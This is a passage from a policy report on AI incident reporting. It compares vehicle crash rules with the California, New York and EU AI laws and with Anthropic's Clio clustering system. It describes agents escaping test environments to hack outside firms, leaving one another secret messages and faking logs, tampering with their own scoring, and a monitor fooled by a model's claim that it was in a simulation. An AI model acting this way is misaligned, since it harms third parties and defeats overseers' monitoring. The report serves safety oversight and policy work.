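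Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It then reran the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing and that the models had acted recklessly.

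Each incident therefore involved at least two faults. Closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have made the models more careful. A developer that stopped at the first explanation might have fixed the network and still released a model with the second fault.

One model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, and Anthropic initially treated this as grounds for cautious optimism. But in most of the reruns, the same model continued. An investigator with only the original record would probably have counted the stop as evidence of a working safeguard, when that safeguard usually failed.

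Anthropic now has a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to seal their networks by default, check them before every test, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts must also specify what a model may do, not just claim that it has no internet access.

The company also tested its monitors on the old incidents. Its live blocking system caught such behavior reliably, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. ODI's dependence on Tesla's narratives was similar, since in both cases the main evidence was an account by the party under investigation.

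### Did one disclosure lead to the next?

Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, as the company itself said. Irregular became involved through that review and notified the other developers within days, so the disclosure probably led indirectly to the Meta and Google cases too.

The public learned of them more slowly. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known since late July but had decided the incidents did not require public disclosure. Irregular said that weeks before Google's confirmation it had fixed all the issues it knew of, so the delay may not have put anyone else at risk, but it kept outsiders from seeing how many of the incidents had the same source.

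Irregular had in effect become a shared reporting channel because several competitors happened to use it. Without a common supplier, each developer would have had to rely on the others to publish. United's 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA because the airlines similarly lacked a shared channel.

If OpenAI had told other developers through a proper channel in late May that its agents were going online without permission, Anthropic might have started its review about eight weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the incidents from January to May, but it could have led to earlier warnings for the victims and limited any later incidents.

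This assumes that OpenAI would have sent a report. Its staff saw the signs but did not think them serious enough to stop a test, so they might not have reported them if the decision were left to the company. An objective trigger, such as any unplanned internet access during a test, would work better, for the same reason that NHTSA defines a crash broadly. Reports would also need a common identifier for incidents that share a source, so that one misconfigured test was not counted as several independent failures.

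Disclosing an incident can expose a company to legal action. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. A developer that expects this may search less thoroughly for its own incidents. Some protection for companies that report promptly, like the FAA's waiver for pilots, would reduce that problem, though it should not cover a company that hides what it knows.

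Developers and governments have begun to set up more regular reporting. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned model behavior and included six reports from the previous six months. The following month, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

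Although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents only from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

### Clustering conversations

Anthropic could search its records for internet access because OpenAI's disclosure had told it what to look for. To find problems that nobody has thought of, a developer can group conversations automatically and look for unexpected groups. Reading them all would be impossible, and it would also invade users' privacy. *Clio* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that tries to solve both problems:

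1. A language model extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system converts one of these descriptions into an embedding and groups similar conversations with K-means, the algorithm that Palit and colleagues applied to the Order's files.
3. It removes groups that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
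5. Another model checks the summaries for private information.

Analysts then browse the summaries, moving from broad subjects to narrower ones, and can find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic used the system to identify a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

To test the system, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. But faults are harder to find than topics. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs affected conversations on many subjects, from cooking to code, so grouping by subject would have spread the affected conversations across many groups. An analyst would have had to group them by something else, such as whether the user complained about the answer.

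Even that would have done little to reveal sycophancy, because many of the affected users were probably pleased. The system would have needed to check whether ChatGPT had agreed with something it should have challenged, and someone who thought to check for that could have written a release test for it.

Clustering can also miss rare failures, because such systems leave out groups below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from these systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. At that setting, a failure rarer than one in 20,000 would not appear in a sample of a million conversations. The six runs in Anthropic's first review would also have been missed, although they were among the most serious failures the company has reported. Lowering the minimum would reveal more rare failures, but summaries of very small groups are more likely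 to expose private information about someone. Clustering is therefore best suited to common, moderately harmful failures, and developers need targeted searches for rare and severe ones.

### What developers can and can't see

A developer with full logs can go back to conversations that nobody reported, as Anthropic did with its test records. It also knows how much people use its products, so Anthropic could express its routing fault as a share of all requests. ODI had to ask Tesla for mileage before it could calculate a crash rate.

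Crash investigation has no real equivalent to reruns, because ODI can test a car on a track but can't repeat a fatal crash a hundred times with one detail changed. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. ODI has been trying to get a similar comparison for Tesla's Autopilot remedy since 2024.

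OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment. Developers can also test a suspected cause by recreating it. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to its own incidents, so it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such tasks can cause this behavior, but not that they caused the actual incidents.

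A developer can't learn from any of this what happens after a conversation ends. OpenAI can count the conversations that took place while the sycophantic update was live, but not how many people quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative after the model encouraged them to, unless they came back and mentioned it. Doctors, families and the police may see the harm without knowing that a chatbot was involved, just as police crash records don't show whether a car's automation was on. If people run a model on their own computers, its developer may not have the conversation either.

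Vehicle regulators usually know that someone was hurt but struggle to find out what the software did, whereas an AI developer has the logs but may not know that anyone was hurt. The developer could learn about more of these harms by giving hospitals, schools and relatives a simple way to report them, with a date and, if known, an account name so that its staff could find the conversation. The reports would be incomplete and sometimes wrong, but the developer could check them against its logs.

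## AI incident reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems, although no reporting law required them to disclose it. California already had a reporting law, but the break-ins did not trigger it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has one set of rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and another, now largely postponed, for high-risk uses of AI.

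### California: four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES):

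- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

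A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in tests designed to produce it.

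Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers may amend the report if they learn more later, but they don't have to. Cruise's report on the San Francisco crash could have included all four items and still left out the dragging, as it did.

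In August 2026 an OES official told a legislative hearing that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. That conclusion is open to dispute because outside investigators reported later that month that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log comes close to deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would hide what they did.

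The state could still argue that the deception did not show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Whether it did is a difficult judgment, and the developer makes it first. The Order avoids this problem by defining a crash broadly.

An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A California State Assembly analysis likewise described the bill's purpose as tracking severe or high-risk events. A high reporting threshold makes sense for an emergency office that needs to know about disasters, but it is poorly suited to finding a type of failure before a disaster happens.

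Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has filed a report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and OES does not have to produce its first annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information until January 2027. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

OES has few ways to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a policy group's critique, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify it and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. Members of the public can also file reports through an online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, although OES may choose not to review them. A victim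 could use the portal, but may not know whose model was responsible. For example, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if its revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. The Act encourages but does not require reports from developers whose models fall below the computing threshold, however capable those models are.

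California may soon widen the rules. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents." The resulting recommendations call for more incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

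The executive order's questions also covered having independent organizations verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. They did not cover checking whether developers report all their incidents, the weakness NHTSA encountered with Tesla.

### New York: an earlier deadline for the same incidents

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, after Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law.

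The amended text published by the New York State Senate defines a critical safety incident as SB 53 does. If New York's regulator interprets the definition as California's has, an incident like the Hugging Face breach will not be reportable there either.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in timing. It requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If engineers find logs on Monday that strongly suggest a model has disabled its monitoring, and confirm it two weeks later, the New York report is probably due on Thursday of the first week. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, which would give it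 15 days from then.

New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the law, whereas California's OES has no such broad power, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the department and help pay for the office that oversees them, and the department will publish a list of registered developers. The list resembles the Order's list of named companies and makes it easier to notice a developer that never files anything.

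Penalties start at $1 million for a first violation and reach $3 million for later ones. The department's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2028, a year after the reporting duty begins.

### The European Union: high-risk uses and general-purpose models

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification, to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

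The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must also report within a set time after it, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident: two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other incidents. The provider may first submit an incomplete report if it follows up with a complete one.

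Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This requirement would have been useful in several of ODI's cases, in which companies changed the software while investigators were trying to understand it. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the European Commission. The Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, including providers outside Europe, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

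These reporting rules have little practical effect yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, set new fixed dates for the high-risk rules, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into certain products that EU safety laws already regulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date was August 2, 2026. The postponement is aimed at the requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter of the Act from Article 73, but companies will probably have little to report until the new dates because the reporting duty depends on a system counting as high-risk.

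In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, one stated purpose of the incident reports was early warning. The Commission later listed the guidance as still under preparation.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

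A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as news coverage, social media and police reports, and to tell business customers and users how to report them. The Order, by contrast, counts such information once a company receives it but does not require the company to look for it.

The code has the same deadlines as Article 73 for deaths, critical infrastructure and most other serious harm, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face breach could plausibly count as one. A signatory must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the developer has found, including data on near misses.

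Reports under the code should therefore include much of the information that ODI usually has to request later. But the AI Office does not have to publish the reports, and outsiders cannot see how many it has received or how complete they are.

### How the laws compare with the Order

| | The Order | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2021 | 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, through Article 55 |
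| Who reports | 106 named companies | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Trigger | A crash with automation on shortly before impact | Four critical safety incidents | The same four | Death, other serious harm or a breach of rights | Similar harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 5 days or monthly | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
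| What starts the clock | Any information, even unverified | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Required fields | Detailed form, including versions and a narrative | Four short items | Regulator can set details by rule | Commission template, published in draft | Harm, events, model and response, then root cause |
| Updates | Nine fields, for five-day reports | Optional | Optional | Complete report after an incomplete one | Every four weeks, then a final report |
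| Publication | Monthly, with redactions | Annual summary | Annual summary from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 a day, up to $139 million | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $3 million for repeat violations | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
| Exposure data | No | No | No | No | No, though related near misses count |
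| Power to compel a fix | Recall | None in the Act | No recall power like NHTSA's | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, under the Act |

None of the five requires companies to report how much people use their systems. Usage figures matter even more for AI models than for cars because a model's use can multiply within months, and developers already have them.

The two state laws have the highest reporting thresholds and the shortest forms, so a regulator receives very few reports and has little to compare between them. The EU code requires the fullest account of each incident. Only the Order routinely collects reports of minor events, which ODI used to open the Waymo and Avride investigations.

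### One fault, five deletions

Suppose that in February 2027 five companies are using AI agents to manage their files: an online shop in California, an accounting firm in New York, a school software company in Texas, a parcel company in Germany and a recruiter in France. They bought the agents from three vendors, but all the agents run on the same model from a large developer.

Each company asks its agent to free up storage. The agent finds a database whose password has expired, wrongly concludes that nobody uses the database, and deletes it along with the backups. Each company loses customer records that cost $200,000 to rebuild. The five incidents form a failure class because one change to how the model treats an expired password could prevent them all.

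California would receive no report. Nobody died or was injured, nobody touched the model's weights, and the total damage is $1 million, a thousandth of the catastrophic threshold. Even 5,000 such deletions, totaling $1 billion in damage, would probably not qualify, because the damage has to come from a single incident. If an agent told the shop's staff that the files were safe, that would not count as deception under SB 53, which covers only lies to the developer. New York's law uses the same definition, so its regulator would not receive a report either.

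Article 73 would not yet apply in February 2027. Little would change if the same incidents happened in 2028, because software for deleting old files is not normally high-risk. The recruiter's agent might be high-risk if it also ranked job applicants, and its provider might then have to report the loss to the French authorities as serious harm to property or a breach of rights. That report would cover only one of the five incidents, and the vendor filing it may know nothing about the other vendors' customers.

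The EU code is the most promising route. If the developer has signed it and regards the losses as serious harm to property, it has 15 days to tell the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. It would later have to describe any related pattern. But $200,000 may not count as "serious," and the companies would probably complain to their vendors, not to the developer.

The German and French companies would probably have to notify their data protection authorities within 72 hours, because EU privacy law treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. Each authority would then have one report about a lost database, perhaps without the name of the model.

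| Recipient | Likely reports | Could it see the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| California OES | 0 | No |
| New York regulator | 0 | No |
| National AI authorities in the EU | 0, or 1 from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Office | 0 or 1 | Only if the developer had already found it |
| German and French privacy authorities | 1 each | Not unless they compared cases and knew the model |
| Three vendors | 1 or 2 each | Possibly, for a vendor with two |
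| Developer | Depends on the vendors | Yes, if it searched its logs |

Dividing reports among many recipients makes a pattern much harder to see. Suppose four companies each send a report to one of eight regulators at random, and a regulator becomes suspicious only after receiving three similar reports. There are 8^4, or 4,096, ways to distribute the reports. One regulator receives all four in 8 of them and exactly three in 224, so the chance that any regulator becomes suspicious is 232 / 4,096, or about 6%. A shared database would always contain all four reports.

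More severe harm would not necessarily reveal the pattern. If a sixth agent deleted an ambulance service's dispatch records and a patient died, the developer might have to report a loss of control to California and New York. But SB 53 does not define "loss of control," so the developer could argue that the agent had made a mistake while following instructions. Even if the developer did file a report, the regulators would know about the fatal case but not the five earlier ones.

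### Adapting the Order to general-purpose AI

Under a rule modeled on the Order, the developer would have to report all five deletions it knew about, even those it considered unimportant. ODI opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving based on four crashes and its investigation of comma.ai based on five, so five reports that describe the agent's actions well could be enough for a regulator to start asking questions.

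The hard part is finding an equivalent of a crash, a physical event that police, passengers and repair shops can usually recognize. Some failures of AI agents are almost as definite, such as permanently deleting data, entering a computer system without permission or making a payment the user did not authorize. A rule could list such events and set a minimum loss, as NHTSA did with its $1,000 threshold for some ADS crashes.

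Incident reports are a poor tool for finding failures that are spread over many interactions, such as a chatbot encouraging thousands of people's false beliefs. An individual conversation may look harmless, and the user may like it. MAUDE has a similar limitation, with no good way to record a medical model that slowly becomes less accurate. Regular measurements of a model's behavior would work better, and developers could report them on a fixed schedule, as California already requires for risk assessments of their own internal use.

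The Order also depends on NHTSA knowing which companies to ask, and it can list about a hundred. An AI reporting rule could easily name the largest model developers, as New York's register will, but the people who lose data are customers of the thousands of businesses that build products on those models. Requiring all of these businesses to file reports would be expensive, and many would not know which model their product was using on the day of an incident. It seems more practical to put the main duty on developers and large vendors, and to require vendors to pass on any qualifying complaint with a date and an account number. The AI Act already requires organizations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents.

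Developers change models often and might replace the model behind the deletions before the first report was due. A report would therefore have to identify the exact model, the instructions the vendor gave it and the tools it could use. Even these details might not identify a fault like Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, so developers should probably have to keep the old version and the relevant logs long enough to rerun the incident. The Order has no such rule for carmakers, few of which could rerun a crash.

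Much of the Order's force comes from NHTSA's separate power over recalls. A developer that hosts its own AI model can change it for every customer within hours, so an AI recall could be much quicker than replacing truck wheels. A recall would be much harder for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot force users to adopt a fix, just as comma.ai cannot force one on the developers of modified openpilot versions.

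California's proposed shutdown power would fill part of this gap, but it is meant for emergencies. A regulator is unlikely to shut down a model used by millions of people because it deleted five databases. For faults of that size, it would be more useful for the regulator to have the power to require a particular fix and evidence that it worked.

### Designs from the OECD and researchers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a standard reporting format in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The format has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including details of the harm, the people affected and the AI system. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has caused harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could.

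A common format would let regulators combine the reports about the five deletions, even if each report had gone to a different country. The European Commission has said it wants its approach to align with the OECD's. But the format would not require anyone to file, and because only seven of its criteria are mandatory, reports could lack the technical details needed to connect them, as many of the Order's narratives do.

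*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats design as a set of choices, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made. The paper starts with the system's purpose, because a regulator that wants to punish violations needs different reports from one that wants companies to learn from mistakes. SB 53 has this conflict, since its findings mention tracking emerging risks but its definition of an incident mainly covers disasters.

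*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. The vehicle cases support this design. ODI found Avride's lane changes through mandatory reports, phantom braking through owners and the school bus violations through the press, and would have missed at least one if it had relied on a single source. California's portal already accepts public reports, but only for the same four kinds of incident, so a shop owner whose database is deleted has no obvious place to report it.

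Another approach is to report flaws before they cause incidents. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may affect, because the same flaw often works on several companies' models. This approach would have suited the misconfigured tests at Irregular. It would help less with failures that appear only in ordinary use, such as the expired password, unless a researcher happened to test for them.

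### Burden, confidentiality and liability

Reporting would become a serious expense for large AI developers only if the trigger were very broad, although cost is the usual objection to broader reporting. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report and $126.29 an hour, 1,000 reports would cost a developer about $253,000. That is about 0.05% of $500 million, the revenue above which California and New York treat a developer as large. The true cost would be higher, since lawyers would want to review each report and staff would have to investigate many complaints that turned out not to qualify.

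Regulators also need staff time to screen the reports. NHTSA's estimates imply an average of about 41 minutes per report, so 1,000 would take about 690 hours, a third of one employee's year. AI incident reports would probably take longer, because AI incidents vary more than crashes. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape California's approach for years in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They also think the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A sensible compromise would be to require full reports for severe incidents and a short monthly table for minor ones, along with the number of times the system was used.

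AI companies have a stronger case for confidentiality than carmakers do, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped a test environment could help someone repeat the attack. California's legislature cited this kind of danger as its reason for keeping reports secret. But SB 53 keeps every report secret permanently, including reports of faults the developer has already fixed. Researchers have used the Order's public files to estimate Waymo's crash rate, correct duplicate reports and show how much Tesla redacts. Nobody outside government could do similar work with an annual summary, which may well combine a handful of incidents into a few totals.

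Software security researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. A regulator could adopt a similar compromise by releasing a description of each incident after the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, without the details an attacker would need.

Liability may be the harder problem, because a report that an agent destroyed a customer's data is useful evidence for that customer's lawyer, and SB 53 has no waiver for developers that report promptly. The law also allows California officials to pass reports to other authorities. A developer might therefore decide that an ambiguous incident falls below the threshold, and the vague wording of the four categories makes that easy.

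US law already bars people who sue over an accident from using the NTSB's reports as evidence. A similar rule could keep an incident report out of court while leaving the victim free to prove the same facts with logs and witnesses. The rule would not prevent damage to a company's reputation, and it should not protect a false report. Cruise's case suggests that protection alone would not be enough, because its staff left out the dragging even though the company already faced penalties for an incomplete report.

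### Federal proposals and state laws

At the beginning of December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI but had passed none, so incident reporting to the federal government still depended largely on the White House task force's October instruction to disclose incidents immediately. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and his administration wants Congress to override state laws on AI development. DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets.

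A single national system would have advantages, since it would put all the reports in one place and an agency with technical staff could run it. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed an earlier California bill, told Mission Local that he still preferred federal regulation. ARI objects specifically to copying SB 53 nationally, because that would give every state a law with no systematic verification. It would also extend a definition that missed the most prominent incidents of 2026.

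Under both state laws, the state regulator can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. In New York, the developer must still send the state copies of its reports. California does not require this, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports unless the federal agency chose to share them.
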